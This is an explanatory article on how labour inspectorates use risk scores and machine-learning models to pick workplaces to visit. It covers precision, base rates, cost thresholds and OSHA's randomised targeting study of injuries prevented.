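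Inspectors must deal with any acute danger they find, but they can't always widen a visit to cover other subjects. They can, however, rate the business a high priority for another visit and list the subjects to check. A visit that finds nothing on its own subject may therefore still provide a good reason for the next one. Inspectors gave 12,004 of these high-priority ratings between 2019 and 2024. Ekle thinks that using them more systematically in planning could have led to more hits and fewer *bomturer*, or wasted trips.

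An authority needs to record separately whether the flag's prediction was correct and whether the visit found anything worth correcting. If it counts any violation as a success, a useless system can look good. Suppose inspectors find a violation at 74% of the workplaces they visit. A system that picked at random from the visited workplaces and flagged them for undeclared work would then appear to be right about three times in four. Counting only undeclared work tests the system fairly but leaves out the benefit to staff when a visit corrects other violations.

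### Violations that the inspector missed

OSHA looks more closely at how a state carries out inspections when the share that find no violation is more than 20% above or below the national average. In New Mexico, 63% of safety inspections found no violation, compared with 29% nationally, and 49% of health inspections found none, compared with 36% nationally, according to OSHA's *FY 2016 Follow-up Federal Annual Monitoring and Evaluation* (2019). Inspectors took no samples in 114 of the state's 121 health inspections. Without an air sample, an inspector will struggle to show that dust exceeds a legal limit, so some of those workplaces may have passed because inspectors took no measurements.

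High staff turnover can also affect the share of compliant visits, according to OSHA's evaluation of Washington State for the same year. A new inspector may miss what an experienced one would have noticed.

Aviation inspectors have had similar problems. In its 1998 report *Aviation Safety*, the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, questioned whether inspections without reported problems meant that the industry was obeying the rules. Many inspectors did not report everything they saw, and inspections were often not thorough enough to detect many violations. The inspectors' database also did not separate major violations from minor ones.

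A missed violation is usually the worst outcome of a visit for the workers, who remain in danger or underpaid after the authority has recorded their employer as compliant. It also makes the system's precision look lower than it is, and the wrong result may later end up in a model's training data.

### Violations put right before the visit

Employers who know that an inspector is coming can fix some problems first. In 2025 Norwegian inspectors announced 94% of their on-site visits on muscle pain and mental strain, but only 9% of those on pay and conditions. Inspectors still found violations in 84% of the visits on muscle pain and mental strain, so advance notice doesn't make most violations disappear. But the subjects differ too much for us to work out, by comparing them, how many violations employers fixed before the visit.

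If the notice prompted the employer to act, the visit has helped the workers even though the records show no violation. If the employer acted months earlier for other reasons, the flag was based on old information. An inspector could tell these cases apart by asking when the employer made the change and recording the answer.

A small difference in timing can turn a hit into a false alarm. California's inspectors marked 8,578 of the 13,410 violations they recorded in fiscal year 2024, or 64%, as "corrected during inspection". If the employers had made the same corrections the day before, none of these violations would have been recorded. The label is not always reliable, though. When OSHA reviewed California's files for the previous year, 11 of the 28 cases with this label lacked evidence that the inspector had seen or checked the correction.

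### How much time an empty visit takes

The Norwegian ratings suggest that visits where inspectors find no violations take less of their time than visits where they find some. Inspectors found violations in 47% of the visits that took less time than usual, 80% of those that took the usual time and 93% of those that took more.

Visits that find no violation are often shorter than usual, but they still take up substantial inspection time. About half of them took less time than usual, almost half took the usual time and about 4% took more.

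Inspectors rated the whole case, from planning to closure, so much of the difference between quick and slow cases probably comes from follow-up work. They issued an order in 23% of the quick cases and 80% of the slow ones. They took an average of 21 days to send the report in the quick cases and 49 in the slow ones. Inspectors spend this extra time getting violations corrected, which is the purpose of the visit. The link could also exist partly because an inspector in a hurry is likely to find less.

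Ekle's analysis cannot quantify the saving because nobody recorded the hours, and it does not cover employers' time. An authority setting a threshold would need both figures to decide how many empty visits to accept.

### The Norwegian dispute of 2017

In May 2017, Vibeke Madsen of Virke, a Norwegian employers' organisation, complained in an opinion piece for the broadcaster NRK that the labour inspectorate inspected the wrong business one time in three. She wrote that it spent too much time on social calls to reputable firms while criminals got away.

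Her figure may come from the share of visits that ended without a formal response. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, had reported that the inspectorate responded formally in 65% of its 17,939 inspections in 2015, so the other 35% ended without a formal response. If this was the source, the "wrong" businesses included some with minor faults, some with violations that the inspector missed and some that had just fixed their problems.

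Researchers from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, replied in Nordic Labour Journal's *Risk-based inspections on the wrong track?*. They had studied documents and interviewed officials at the Nordic inspectorates. They found little evidence that the authorities lacked the will to look for risk, but argued that they lacked good enough data and methods for choosing among so many businesses. The researchers added that employers, unions, politicians and researchers disagree about which risks are most serious, and that there is no objective way to compare different kinds of risk. These groups may therefore disagree about whether a visit was essential or wasted.

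The reply answers the charge of ill will well, but it doesn't address the figure of one in three. People who disagree about whether back injuries matter more than unpaid wages can still count how many visits about wages find a violation. SINTEF also had an interest in the subject. Less than five months later, Dahl and colleagues presented their work on choosing workplaces by machine learning under SINTEF's name.

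The researchers were nevertheless right that the choice of risk matters. Madsen wanted fewer fruitless visits and more action against criminals, but sending more inspectors after criminals could easily have meant more visits that found nothing. In 2025 inspectors found violations in 84% of their visits on muscle pain and mental strain, nearly half of which were in health, social care and education. They found violations in only 45% of the visits meant to help foreign workers claim their rights, which were part of the effort against work-related crime.

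## How many false alarms must be accepted to reach more violations?

To reach more violators with its current model, an authority must inspect workplaces further down the ranking, where more of the flags are false alarms. With better data or a better model, it can sometimes reach more violators with fewer fruitless visits.

Suppose a country has 100,000 employers, 10,000 of which have a serious violation, and its inspectorate can make 5,000 visits a year. If it chooses employers at random, it will find about 500 violators. If it instead visits the 5,000 employers with the highest risk scores, and 30% of them have a serious violation, it will find 1,500 violators, three times as many. The other 3,500 visits will be to employers without a serious violation. Coverage will be only 15%, because 8,500 violators will get no visit. These figures rest on the generous assumption that inspectors notice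 every serious violation at the workplaces they visit.

A precision of 30% is realistic for some kinds of inspection. In the French region of Lorraine, 65 of 209 targeted actions against undeclared work in 2024 (31%) led to a demand for unpaid contributions on concealed employment, according to a parliamentary question published by the National Assembly. The question gives no details of how officials chose the targets.

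### From error rates to precision

Call the number of employers N, the base rate b, the coverage c and the false positive rate f. The system correctly flags N × b × c violators and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f other employers. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

In the example, b is 10%, c is 15%, and f is 3,500 out of 90,000, or 3.9%. The formula gives 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.035), which is 30%.

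It is often easier to work with the number of correct flags for each false alarm:

correct flags per false alarm = b/(1 − b) × c/f

The first fraction depends only on the employers, who include one violator for every nine others. The second shows that the model is about 3.9 times as likely to flag a violator as another employer. Multiplying them gives 0.43 correct flags per false alarm, or three for every seven.

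If only 2% of the employers have a serious violation and the error rates stay the same, the model correctly flags 300 of the 2,000 violators and wrongly flags about 3,800 of the other 98,000 employers. Its precision falls to about 7%. Selecting by flag is still much better than selecting at random, which would find a violator in 2% of visits. But an inspector who used to find a serious violation in three visits out of ten would now do so in about one out of fourteen, and might well conclude that the model had stopped working.

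In the Norwegian experiment, AdaBoost reached a precision of 84% on data with a base rate of 74%, but it flagged violators only about 1.8 times as often as compliant workplaces. By the same calculation, with those error rates, its precision would be about 17% at a base rate of 10% and under 4% at a base rate of 2%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to correct individual scores for a change in the base rate. A score of 50% from a model trained on the Norwegian data would correspond to a probability of about 4% in a population where a tenth of workplaces were violators. The correction assumes that violators and compliant workplaces each have the same mix of features in the new population as in the training data. That is a strong assumption when the training data cover only workplaces that inspectors chose to visit.

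Base rates can vary widely within one country. HCFiPS's *Synthèse Fraude sociale 2025* (2026), from France's advisory council on the funding of social protection, estimates that undeclared work cost between 1.5% and 1.9% of the social contributions due in the private sector. It estimates that micro-entrepreneurs, self-employed people under a simplified scheme, evaded between 18.8% and 23.6% of their contributions, and that platform delivery riders evaded 82%. These are shares of money, not of people or firms, so they can't be used directly in the formula. But with differences this large, most of a model's flags could be correct in one group and nearly all of them false in another, even if its error rates were the same in every group.

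### Going further down the ranking

Suppose the authority lowers the threshold until the system flags 20,000 employers, 20% of them correctly. Coverage rises from 15% to 40%, but there are now 16,000 false alarms. Dividing the ranking into parts shows what the extra coverage costs:

| Part of the ranking | Violators | Other employers | Other employers per violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 2.3 |
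| Next 15,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 5 |
| Remaining 80,000 | 6,000 | 74,000 | 12.3 |

When precision falls from 30% to 20%, only 17% of the additional flags are correct. Even with 20,000 flags, most violators are among the 80,000 employers the system hasn't flagged.

British minimum-wage enforcement shows how hard this effect can be to measure. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, investigates underpayment. According to the UK government's *National Living Wage and National Minimum Wage*, HMRC closed almost 3,200 cases in 2022–23, and more than 900 of them ended with arrears for workers. The following year it closed 4,642 cases, but again only around 900 ended with arrears, according to UK government figures. The share with arrears therefore fell from about 28% to 19%.

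The extra cases look more useful when judged by the number of employers found non-compliant. The government publishes a "strike rate", the share of closed investigations that found an employer non-compliant, which was 33% in 2022–23. For 2023–24, the UK government's *National Living Wage and National Minimum Wage* (2025) first gave 20%, then corrected it to 30%. If 30% is right, HMRC found roughly 340 more non-compliant employers than the year before, although the number of cases with arrears hardly changed. HMRC had also shifted its focus to employers with less access to specialist help, so neither measure isolates the effect of more investigations.

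Oregon's safety inspectorate also reaches further than most, with inspections in fiscal year 2024 equal to 3.1% of the state's establishments, compared with a national average of 1%. OSHA reports that Oregon's inspectors found violations in 64% of safety inspections, slightly below the national average of 67%, and in 67% of health inspections, well above the average of 56%. As in California, though, when inspectors found violations, they recorded fewer in the group that includes serious ones, with 1.26 per inspection compared with 1.74 nationally. OSHA suggests that the large number of unprogrammed inspections may be one reason. States differ in too many other ways for these figures to show the effect of reaching further.

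### When a visit is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a workplace has a violation, V the value of finding it and C the cost of a visit. On average the visit produces a benefit of p × V, so it is worthwhile when p × V is greater than C. Dividing by V gives the threshold:

visit when p > C/V

If finding a serious violation is worth five visits, the inspectorate should visit workplaces where the probability of finding one is above 20%. It has to apply this threshold to each employer's own probability, not to the average for the list. The 20,000 flagged employers in the example have an average probability of exactly 20%, so visiting all of them would break even, but only because the gain from the top 5,000 offsets the loss from the next 15,000, whose average probability is 17%.

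This rule is a simple case of a formula in Elkan's paper that assigns a separate cost to each combination of decision and outcome. The costs need not be money, and they can differ from case to case. Acting on an unlikely possibility can be right. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Similarly, an inspectorate with a threshold of 20% should expect about four in five visits near the threshold to find nothing serious, even if it makes every decision correctly.

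Elkan also warns that it is easy to measure the costs inconsistently. A visit takes staff time whether or not it finds a violation. If an analyst counts that time only for visits that find nothing, the threshold becomes C/(C + V), which is 17% instead of 20% when a finding is worth five visits. The error is larger when a finding is worth only two visits, because the threshold is then 33% instead of 50%. The documentation for scikit-learn, the software library Flogard and Mengshoel used, gives an example in which correct decisions cost nothing and a missed bad loan costs five times as much as a false alarm. It cites Elkan for a threshold of 1/5, but Elkan's formula gives 1/6 for those costs.

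Visits that find no violation may also cost less, as the Norwegian time ratings suggest. Suppose such a visit costs half as much as a successful one, and a finding is worth five times the cost of a successful visit. The threshold is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 − 1), or about 11%. An authority that assumed every visit costs as much as a successful one would set its threshold at 20%, almost twice as high.

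Few inspectorates know the value of a finding. For OSHA inspections, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), estimated an average social benefit of about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times what it cost the agency. Using that ratio as V/C would give a threshold of just under 3%. This is a rough guide, because the estimate averages over all inspections, including those that found nothing, and leaves out employers' costs. But even the 80,000 lowest-ranked employers in the example have an average probability of 7.5%, well above that threshold. Under this rule, the authority should inspect most of the country's employers, which it can't do.

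### When the visits run out first

An authority that can make 5,000 visits will usually choose the 5,000 employers with the highest scores. The lowest score in that group becomes the threshold, even if the cost rule would have given a different one. The cost rule still applies in a sense, but the cost of a visit is now the benefit inspectors would have produced by going elsewhere.

Other public services evaluate their models this way. A team offering mental health support to people at risk of jail could contact 100 people a month, so *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) compared models by their precision among the 100 people with the highest scores. In the final year of test data, 82 of those 100 went to jail. For housing inspections in San José, California, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) used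 precision among the 500 properties most likely to have a serious violation. In the invented country, the median threshold from the Norwegian experiment would produce 50,000 flags, but inspectors could make only 5,000 visits.

Flogard and Mengshoel call precision "arguably the most important statistic" for labour inspection and coverage desirable but less important. When the number of visits is fixed, however, the two always rise and fall together:

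coverage = visits × precision / number of violators

In the example, each extra percentage point of precision among the 5,000 visits means 50 more violators found and half a percentage point more coverage, so the authority doesn't have to choose between precision and coverage. Precision is less useful when the length of the list can vary, because a system could reach 100% precision by flagging only one notorious employer.

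The formula can also be used to estimate how many more violators extra staff could find. If the ranking is sound, the 1,000 employers just below the cut-off should include at least as many violators as an average 1,000 from the next 15,000. Inspectors could therefore expect to find about 170 or more violators in another 1,000 visits, compared with 100 if the authority chose the employers at random.

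### Rare and grave harms

Precision treats every violation as equally important. Once their seriousness differs, the authority should rank workplaces by the probability of a violation multiplied by the value of finding it. In this invented comparison, a visit costs 1:

| Suspected violation | Probability | Value of finding it | Lowest probability worth a visit | Average benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
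| An unregistered waiter at a restaurant | 40% | 2 | 50% | 0.8 |
| An unsafe roof on a building site | 15% | 20 | 5% | 3 |
| Forced labour on a farm | 1% | 500 | 0.2% | 5 |

Ranking by probability puts the restaurant first, even though it is the only one of the three not worth the cost of a visit. Ranking by average benefit reverses the order. Strictly, the value should be the harm a visit would prevent, which may be less than the harm the employer is causing.

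A rare harm can justify more false alarms if it is serious enough. Suppose that 2% of employers have a lethal hazard and that a model for finding them has the error rates from the main example. Its precision would be about 7%, compared with 30% for serious violations in general. A visit to look for lethal hazards is the better choice if finding one is worth at least a little over four times as much as finding an ordinary serious violation. Most people would probably value it that highly, so choosing the flags with the highest precision would be a mistake here.

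If 100 of the 100,000 employers use forced labour, the same error rates produce 15 correct flags and almost 3,900 false alarms, a precision of 0.4%. These visits are the better choice only if finding one case of forced labour is worth at least as much as finding 78 ordinary serious violations. Some people would accept that too, but inspectors would have to visit about 260 workplaces for each case they found. Few inspectorates could keep this up without better information than a general risk score.

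*Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) rejects putting precision first when police decide how closely to protect victims of violence. A model that is usually right when it labels a case high-risk, but misses most high-risk cases, is "very worthless" to the police because it leaves most of the worst cases unsupervised. The paper scores models on the share of high-risk cases they find and on how often a "no risk" label is correct. Labour inspectorates could use the second measure too, by asking how many of the workplaces they do not inspect have a lethal hazard.

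The comparison with the police is limited because police assessing the risk of repeat violence already know about an earlier incident, while an inspectorate starts with a register of employers who are mostly under no suspicion. Coverage is also as easy to inflate as precision, since a system that flags every employer has 100% coverage. Flogard and Mengshoel's preference for precision is reasonable for data like theirs, which count all violations alike, but it is a poor guide when a few violations cause much more harm than the rest.

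Published results also show that a higher hit rate can come with less benefit to workers. In 2023–24 HMRC identified £7.6 million in arrears for over 52,000 workers, according to the UK government's *National Minimum Wage enforcement and compliance report*. The following year it closed 4,800 cases, about 1,200 of them with arrears, according to the government's *National Minimum Wage* report for 2024–25. The share of cases with arrears rose from about 19% to 25%, which an authority would have called an improvement if it judged its selection by that share. But the arrears fell to £5.8 million, and the number of workers owed money fell by half, to just over 25,000.

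OSHA revived its Site-Specific Targeting programme in 2018. HIOSH's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), the Hawaiian inspectorate's copy of the federal directive, reports on 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024. Inspectors found violations at a larger share of these sites than in other planned inspections outside construction, and found more violations per inspection. OSHA concludes that the programme uses its resources effectively, although the number of serious violations per inspection was about the same as in the other inspections.

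The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers machine learning very promising for choosing inspections but says severity is still difficult to assess. The probability of a rare harm is also difficult to estimate. If the true probability of forced labour on the farm in the table is 0.1% instead of 1%, the average benefit of a visit falls from 5 to 0.5 and the farm drops from first place to last. A model trained on only a handful of known cases can't reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

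### A desk check before the visit

An authority can flag more workplaces than it can visit if someone does a cheaper check first. Suppose officials review the files of all 20,000 flagged employers. They keep 75% of the 4,000 correct flags and 12.5% of the 16,000 false alarms, which leaves 3,000 violators and 2,000 other employers. The authority can visit all 5,000 of them:

| Method | Desk checks | Visits | Violators found | Precision of visits | Coverage of visits |
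|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | 0 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 5% |
| Highest scores | 0 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 15% |
| Desk check of 20,000 flags | 20,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% | 30% |

The desk check doubles the number of violators found, but finding the additional 1,500 takes 20,000 checks, or about 13 for each. At an hour per check, this would occupy about a dozen full-time staff for a year.

If inspectors do the checks themselves, they have less time for visits. Suppose a visit takes 20 hours, including travel and the report. The checks then take as much time as 1,000 visits. In the remaining 4,000 visits, inspectors find 2,400 violators, compared with 1,500 without the checks. The checks stop being worthwhile if each one takes more than an eighth as long as a visit. At an eighth, inspectors have time for only 2,500 visits and, at 60% precision, find the same 1,500 violators.

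The benefit of the check depends heavily on how well officials can tell correct flags from false ones. If they keep 25% of the false alarms instead of 12.5%, 7,000 employers pass the check and only 43% of them are violators. Visiting 4,000 of them would find about 1,700 violators, only 200 more than visiting the top-ranked employers without the check. To do better, officials need information that the model didn't have, such as a recent complaint, a shift rota or the address of a building site. If they only reread the same register entries, they may add little beyond their own opinion of the score.

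The check also discards 1,000 of the 4,000 violators that the system correctly flagged. That may be acceptable when the violation is missing paperwork, but an authority looking for lethal hazards might tell officials to drop a case only when they have evidence that the site is safe. This would keep more of the dangerous sites on the list but would also lead to more unnecessary visits.

CIPP (2024), the professional body for British payroll staff, describes HMRC's "geographical compliance approach", in which HMRC first sends information to employers in an area, then offers support calls to those at high risk, and finally carries out targeted enforcement. An employer who finds a problem through the call can declare it and avoid the usual penalties and public naming. A call costs much less than an investigation, so by the cost rule it is worth making at a much lower probability of a violation.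 Calls suit employers who have made mistakes, but they could prompt an employer who is hiding workers to move them before an inspector arrives.

### Reserving visits

An authority can also reserve part of its capacity for particular sectors or harms instead of ranking all workplaces together. For example, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme uses one injury-rate cut-off for manufacturing and another for the other industries outside construction. Average injury rates differ widely between industries, and OSHA uses separate cut-offs to target both groups equally. The programme's directive does not give the cut-offs.

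OSHA does publish one threshold, for workplaces with rising injury rates. An establishment can go on the list if its rate rose from year to year between 2021 and 2023 and was at least twice the private-sector average in 2022. The agency also draws random samples of establishments that reported unusually few injuries and of those that sent no injury figures. A ranking by reported injuries would put the first group at the bottom and couldn't place the second, so without these samples an employer could avoid planned visits by hiding accidents or not reporting.

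HMRC's geographical approach has a similar purpose, since it aims to reach all employers in a chosen area, including those in sectors that targeted enforcement rarely reached.

In the main example, suppose the authority reassigns the 500 lowest-ranked of its 5,000 visits to a team looking for forced labour. It loses at most 150 ordinary serious violations, and probably fewer, because these workplaces have lower scores than average. If the team chooses workplaces using tip-offs and recruitment records, and 2% of its visits succeed, it finds 10 cases of forced labour. The authority then gives up at most 15 ordinary violations for each case of forced labour, far fewer than the 78 that a general model's error rates would require.

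A fixed reserve of visits has some advantages over a single ranking weighted by severity. The authority doesn't have to decide exactly how many missing contracts equal one case of forced labour, or compare scores from models of very different quality. The reserve also keeps some inspectors working on a rare harm long enough to become good at finding it. But a reserve can easily outlast the reason for it, particularly when a sector or specialist team has come to depend on the visits.

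To check the size of a reserve, the authority can compare the least promising visits in each part of its programme. If the 100 least promising forced-labour visits find nothing year after year, while the 100 least promising ordinary visits regularly find unsafe roofs, it should move some forced-labour visits to checking roofs or choose them differently. It shouldn't do this after one bad year, because with a success rate of 2%, there is about a 13% chance that 100 well-chosen visits will find nothing.

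## Should workplaces be ranked by risk or by what a visit would change?

Precision and coverage are based on the violations that inspectors find or could find, but workers benefit only if something at the workplace changes afterwards. A safety inspectorate can use a model to predict whether a workplace has a violation, how many injuries its workers will suffer, or how many of those injuries a visit would prevent. These predictions can rank the same workplaces differently.

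### A foundry and a warehouse

Take two invented workplaces:

| | Foundry | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation | 90% | 60% |
| Serious injuries over five years without a visit | 20 | 12 |
| Serious injuries over five years with a visit | 19 | 9 |
| Injuries prevented by a visit | 1 | 3 |

Suppose an inspectorate has one visit left and must choose between a foundry and a warehouse. The foundry has the higher risk of both violations and injuries, but its owner has already paid several fines and treats them as a cost of doing business. The warehouse manager has never thought about where forklifts cross the path of people on foot, and will put up barriers the week after an inspector points out the danger. If the inspectorate wants to prevent as many injuries as possible, it should visit the warehouse.

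Statisticians write Y(0) for the number of injuries without a visit and Y(1) for the number with one. The effect of a visit on workplaces with a given set of features, x, is then:

injuries prevented(x) = average of Y(0) − Y(1) among workplaces with features x

Nobody can observe both numbers for the same workplace. If inspectors visit the foundry and skip the warehouse, the records will show 19 injuries at the foundry and 12 at the warehouse, as if the visit had caused injuries. Singleton and Li (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, describe this problem in data from OSHA, which deliberately inspects dangerous workplaces. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit can instead overstate the visit's benefit. If inspectors come after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better anyway.

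Random assignment avoids both problems. If an inspectorate picks at random among similar workplaces, those it picks differ from the rest only by chance, so a later difference in injuries too large to be chance must come from the inspections. This method shows only average effects, but with enough workplaces, researchers can look for the kinds of workplace where inspections have the largest average effect.

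### OSHA's lottery

OSHA had been running such a lottery to choose workplaces for inspection under Site-Specific Targeting. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used it to estimate what the inspections achieved. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries. It put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Each area office entered the number of inspections it expected to complete, and software drew that many workplaces at random from the office's part of the primary list. Offices that finished their primary list moved on to the secondary one.

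The researchers used the lists for 2001 to 2010 and kept only those from which an office had assigned between 5% and 95% of the entries to inspection. After other exclusions, such as recently inspected workplaces, they had 6,977 entries that the program had drawn and 9,164 that it had not, counting a workplace once for each year it was listed. About 57% of the entries were in manufacturing, and most of the others were in transport, warehousing, wholesale trade or nursing homes.

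By the end of the fourth year after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces drawn and 28% of those not drawn, often because a later lottery had picked them. Comparing the two groups directly therefore understates the effect of an inspection. The workplaces drawn had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work). For the workplaces that inspectors visited, Johnson and colleagues estimate a reduction of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years.

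The evidence for an effect is fairly good but not overwhelming. The 3.5% estimate is about twice its standard error, so it just passes the usual test for ruling out chance, which an earlier analysis of the same programme just failed. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reported from that analysis that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries, and called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The earlier figure covers one year less and is not adjusted for workplaces that inspectors visited although the programme had not drawn them. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 0.8 and 2.4 injuries.

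Other comparisons also point to an effect. Workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on a list had about 7% fewer serious injuries the following year than workplaces just below it. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected establishments in California with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection. The inspected establishments had a 9.4% decline in injury rates and a 26% reduction in injury costs, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review.

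### Other ways to choose from the same list

Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections at different workplaces on its lists. They split the lottery sample into two random halves and trained two models on the first half. The models' inputs included industry, location, working hours, past injuries, recent complaints and a score for how promptly the firm paid its bills.

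One model, a Super Learner, combines the predictions of several simpler models. The researchers trained it on workplaces that the lottery had not drawn, to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. The other, a causal forest, consists of many decision trees. These trees group workplaces by how much difference being drawn made to their injuries, rather than by how many injuries they had, as ordinary trees would.

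The researchers applied both models to the second half of the sample and identified the workplaces that each would have chosen. They used the lottery again to measure how many injuries inspections had prevented at those workplaces. Testing on the second half guards against effects that the models had found by luck. The researchers repeated the procedure with 250 different splits and reported the median result. Conversable Economist quotes their comparison of the rules:

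| How OSHA chooses from its lists | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Actual programme: high injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery | 1.0 |
| Most injuries in the past | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

The researchers value the gain from either machine-learning rule at up to $850 million over the decade. In The Regulatory Review, they estimate that up to 16,000 injuries would be prevented, which fits their estimate that a serious injury costs society about $53,500.

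Using past injuries alone, without machine learning, achieved three quarters of the best rule's gain. Conversable Economist suggests this is because injury rates vary so much from year to year. A firm with one bad episode in twenty years can reach the top of a list based on a single year's injuries, even if it has already fixed the problem.

Workplace size is probably another reason. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers, while the machine-learning rules rank them by the number of injuries. A workshop with 50 workers and a rate of 14 has 7 injuries a year, and a plant with 1,000 workers and a rate of 8 has 80. If a visit prevents a tenth of a workplace's injuries, it prevents 0.7 a year at the workshop and 8 at the plant, yet OSHA's rule puts the workshop first. But the comparison holds the number of inspections fixed, not the hours they take. Inspecting the plant properly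 could take several times as long as inspecting the workshop, so the gain per hour of an inspector's time is probably smaller than the table suggests.

### An agency without an experiment

An agency can rank workplaces by the effect of a visit only if it has assigned some inspections by lottery or something close to it. Ranking them by predicted injuries requires only injury records and did almost as well for OSHA, so an agency with decent records and no experiment may be able to get most of the benefit.

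A separate check on the lists for 2007 to 2010 favours predicted injuries even more. Being drawn for inspection prevented 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest estimated effects. These are ranges because the researchers trained the models in two ways, on earlier years only and on the whole decade. The margins of error are too wide to show that ranking by predicted injuries is better, but ranking by the causal forest's estimated effects showed no advantage here.

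The number of injuries a visit prevents is the number that would otherwise have happened multiplied by the share that the visit prevents. If every visit prevented 9% of injuries, ranking workplaces by risk and ranking them by injuries prevented would give the same order. The foundry and the warehouse change places only because a visit prevents 5% of injuries at one and 25% at the other. Such differences may have been rare among the workplaces on OSHA's lists, or they may have been common but impossible for the model to predict, since no register records a manager's willingness to put up barriers.

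Research outside labour inspection supports the second explanation. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) examined five randomised trials of grants for poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied a lot among people with the same risk. Choosing people by estimated benefit worked much better than choosing by risk when the researchers gave the model part of the outcome in advance, which no agency could do. In most of the trials, the data available were not good enough to predict who would benefit.

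Sharma and Wilder also tested what happens without a proper lottery, by removing from the data some of the people who had done best with treatment and some who had done worst without it. Targeting by these biased estimates often still beat targeting by risk, but only where the model could estimate benefits reliably from the full data. An inspectorate with a large archive of ordinary inspections therefore shouldn't dismiss effect-based ranking just because the archive is biased. It should worry more about whether its records contain information that distinguishes the warehouse from the foundry.

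OSHA's results also don't show that ranking workplaces by predicted violations would bring similar gains. The study didn't test a ranking like the one in the Norwegian experiment, where a missing document counted as much as a serious hazard. For undeclared work or underpayment, an authority would need a different measure of harm, such as the number of workers affected or the wages owed to them.

Another objection applies even when the estimates are good. Ranking by effect sends inspectors away from the foundry, where workers are in the most danger, because the owner doesn't listen. Sharma and Wilder found that choosing by benefit usually remained better than choosing by risk, even for a policymaker who gives extra weight to people at high risk, if the estimates were reliable. But the patients and pupils in their trials had no reason to make themselves harder to help, while an employer who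 learned that inspectors avoid stubborn firms would. The estimates also assume an ordinary visit, and an owner who ignores fines may still respond to an order to stop work. A low estimate for the foundry could therefore be a reason to use stronger measures there rather than leave it alone.

### Injuries that employers don't report

All the rules in the OSHA study depend on injuries that employers reported. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that young workers are less likely to tell their employer about an injury, and that small employers are less likely to tell OSHA. Injuries such as amputations usually reach the government's statistics, while hearing loss and carpal tunnel syndrome often don't. But a comparison with compensation claims in 2003 found no systematic under-reporting in the survey that OSHA used, and OSHA's audits found little misreporting.

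Under-reporting biases the estimated 9% reduction in injuries mainly if inspections change how much employers report. If every employer left out a fifth of its injuries, the percentage reduction would be the same. But a firm cited for poor records may start to report more injuries, which would hide part of the benefit, and a firm that wants to avoid another visit may report fewer, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

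To test this, the researchers left out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor injury records. The reduction among workplaces drawn for inspection rose slightly, from about 3.5% to 4%. One would expect this if inspections made some employers report more fully, in which case the main estimate is a little too low. The test can't detect employers who started hiding injuries after a visit and were never caught. The researchers counted only injuries that cause days off work, which helps somewhat because these are harder to hide than minor ones.

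Under-reporting matters more for the ranking itself. Flogard and Mengshoel warned that an employer who hides accidents will look safe under any rule based on injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* reports that, according to OSHA's enforcement data, choosing by injury rate leads inspectors to many compliant firms with high injury rates. This method also misses dangerous firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately or because their hazards haven't seriously hurt anyone yet. The OSHA study can't show how to find these firms, because the researchers removed workplaces that OSHA had listed over doubts about their figures.

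### From OSHA's lists to other workplaces

The gains from the new rules are estimates, since OSHA didn't use them to send out inspectors. The lottery makes these estimates much more credible than an ordinary comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces would, but the researchers had to extend the results to the many listed workplaces outside the lottery sample.

They checked whether this was reasonable by predicting injuries in both groups. The predictions explained 68% of the variation in injuries among workplaces in the lottery sample that were not drawn, and 70% among uninspected workplaces outside it, so the model predicts injuries about equally well in both groups. The researchers couldn't run the same check on the estimated effects, because nobody can observe the true effect at a single workplace. This is another reason for an agency to be more confident in predicted injuries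 than in estimated effects.

The check supports applying the results to the rest of OSHA's lists, but not to workplaces in general. In the private sector, 2.3 workers per 100 had an injury each year that led to days off, lighter duties or a transfer, compared with averages of 12.8 on the primary lists and 7.0 on the secondary ones. Only 38 of the lists' 91,831 entries were in construction, and most entries were for large or medium-sized employers. A visit to a hairdresser with no recorded injuries may prevent very few injuries, or it may prevent problems that injury records don't cover. The OSHA study provides no evidence either way.

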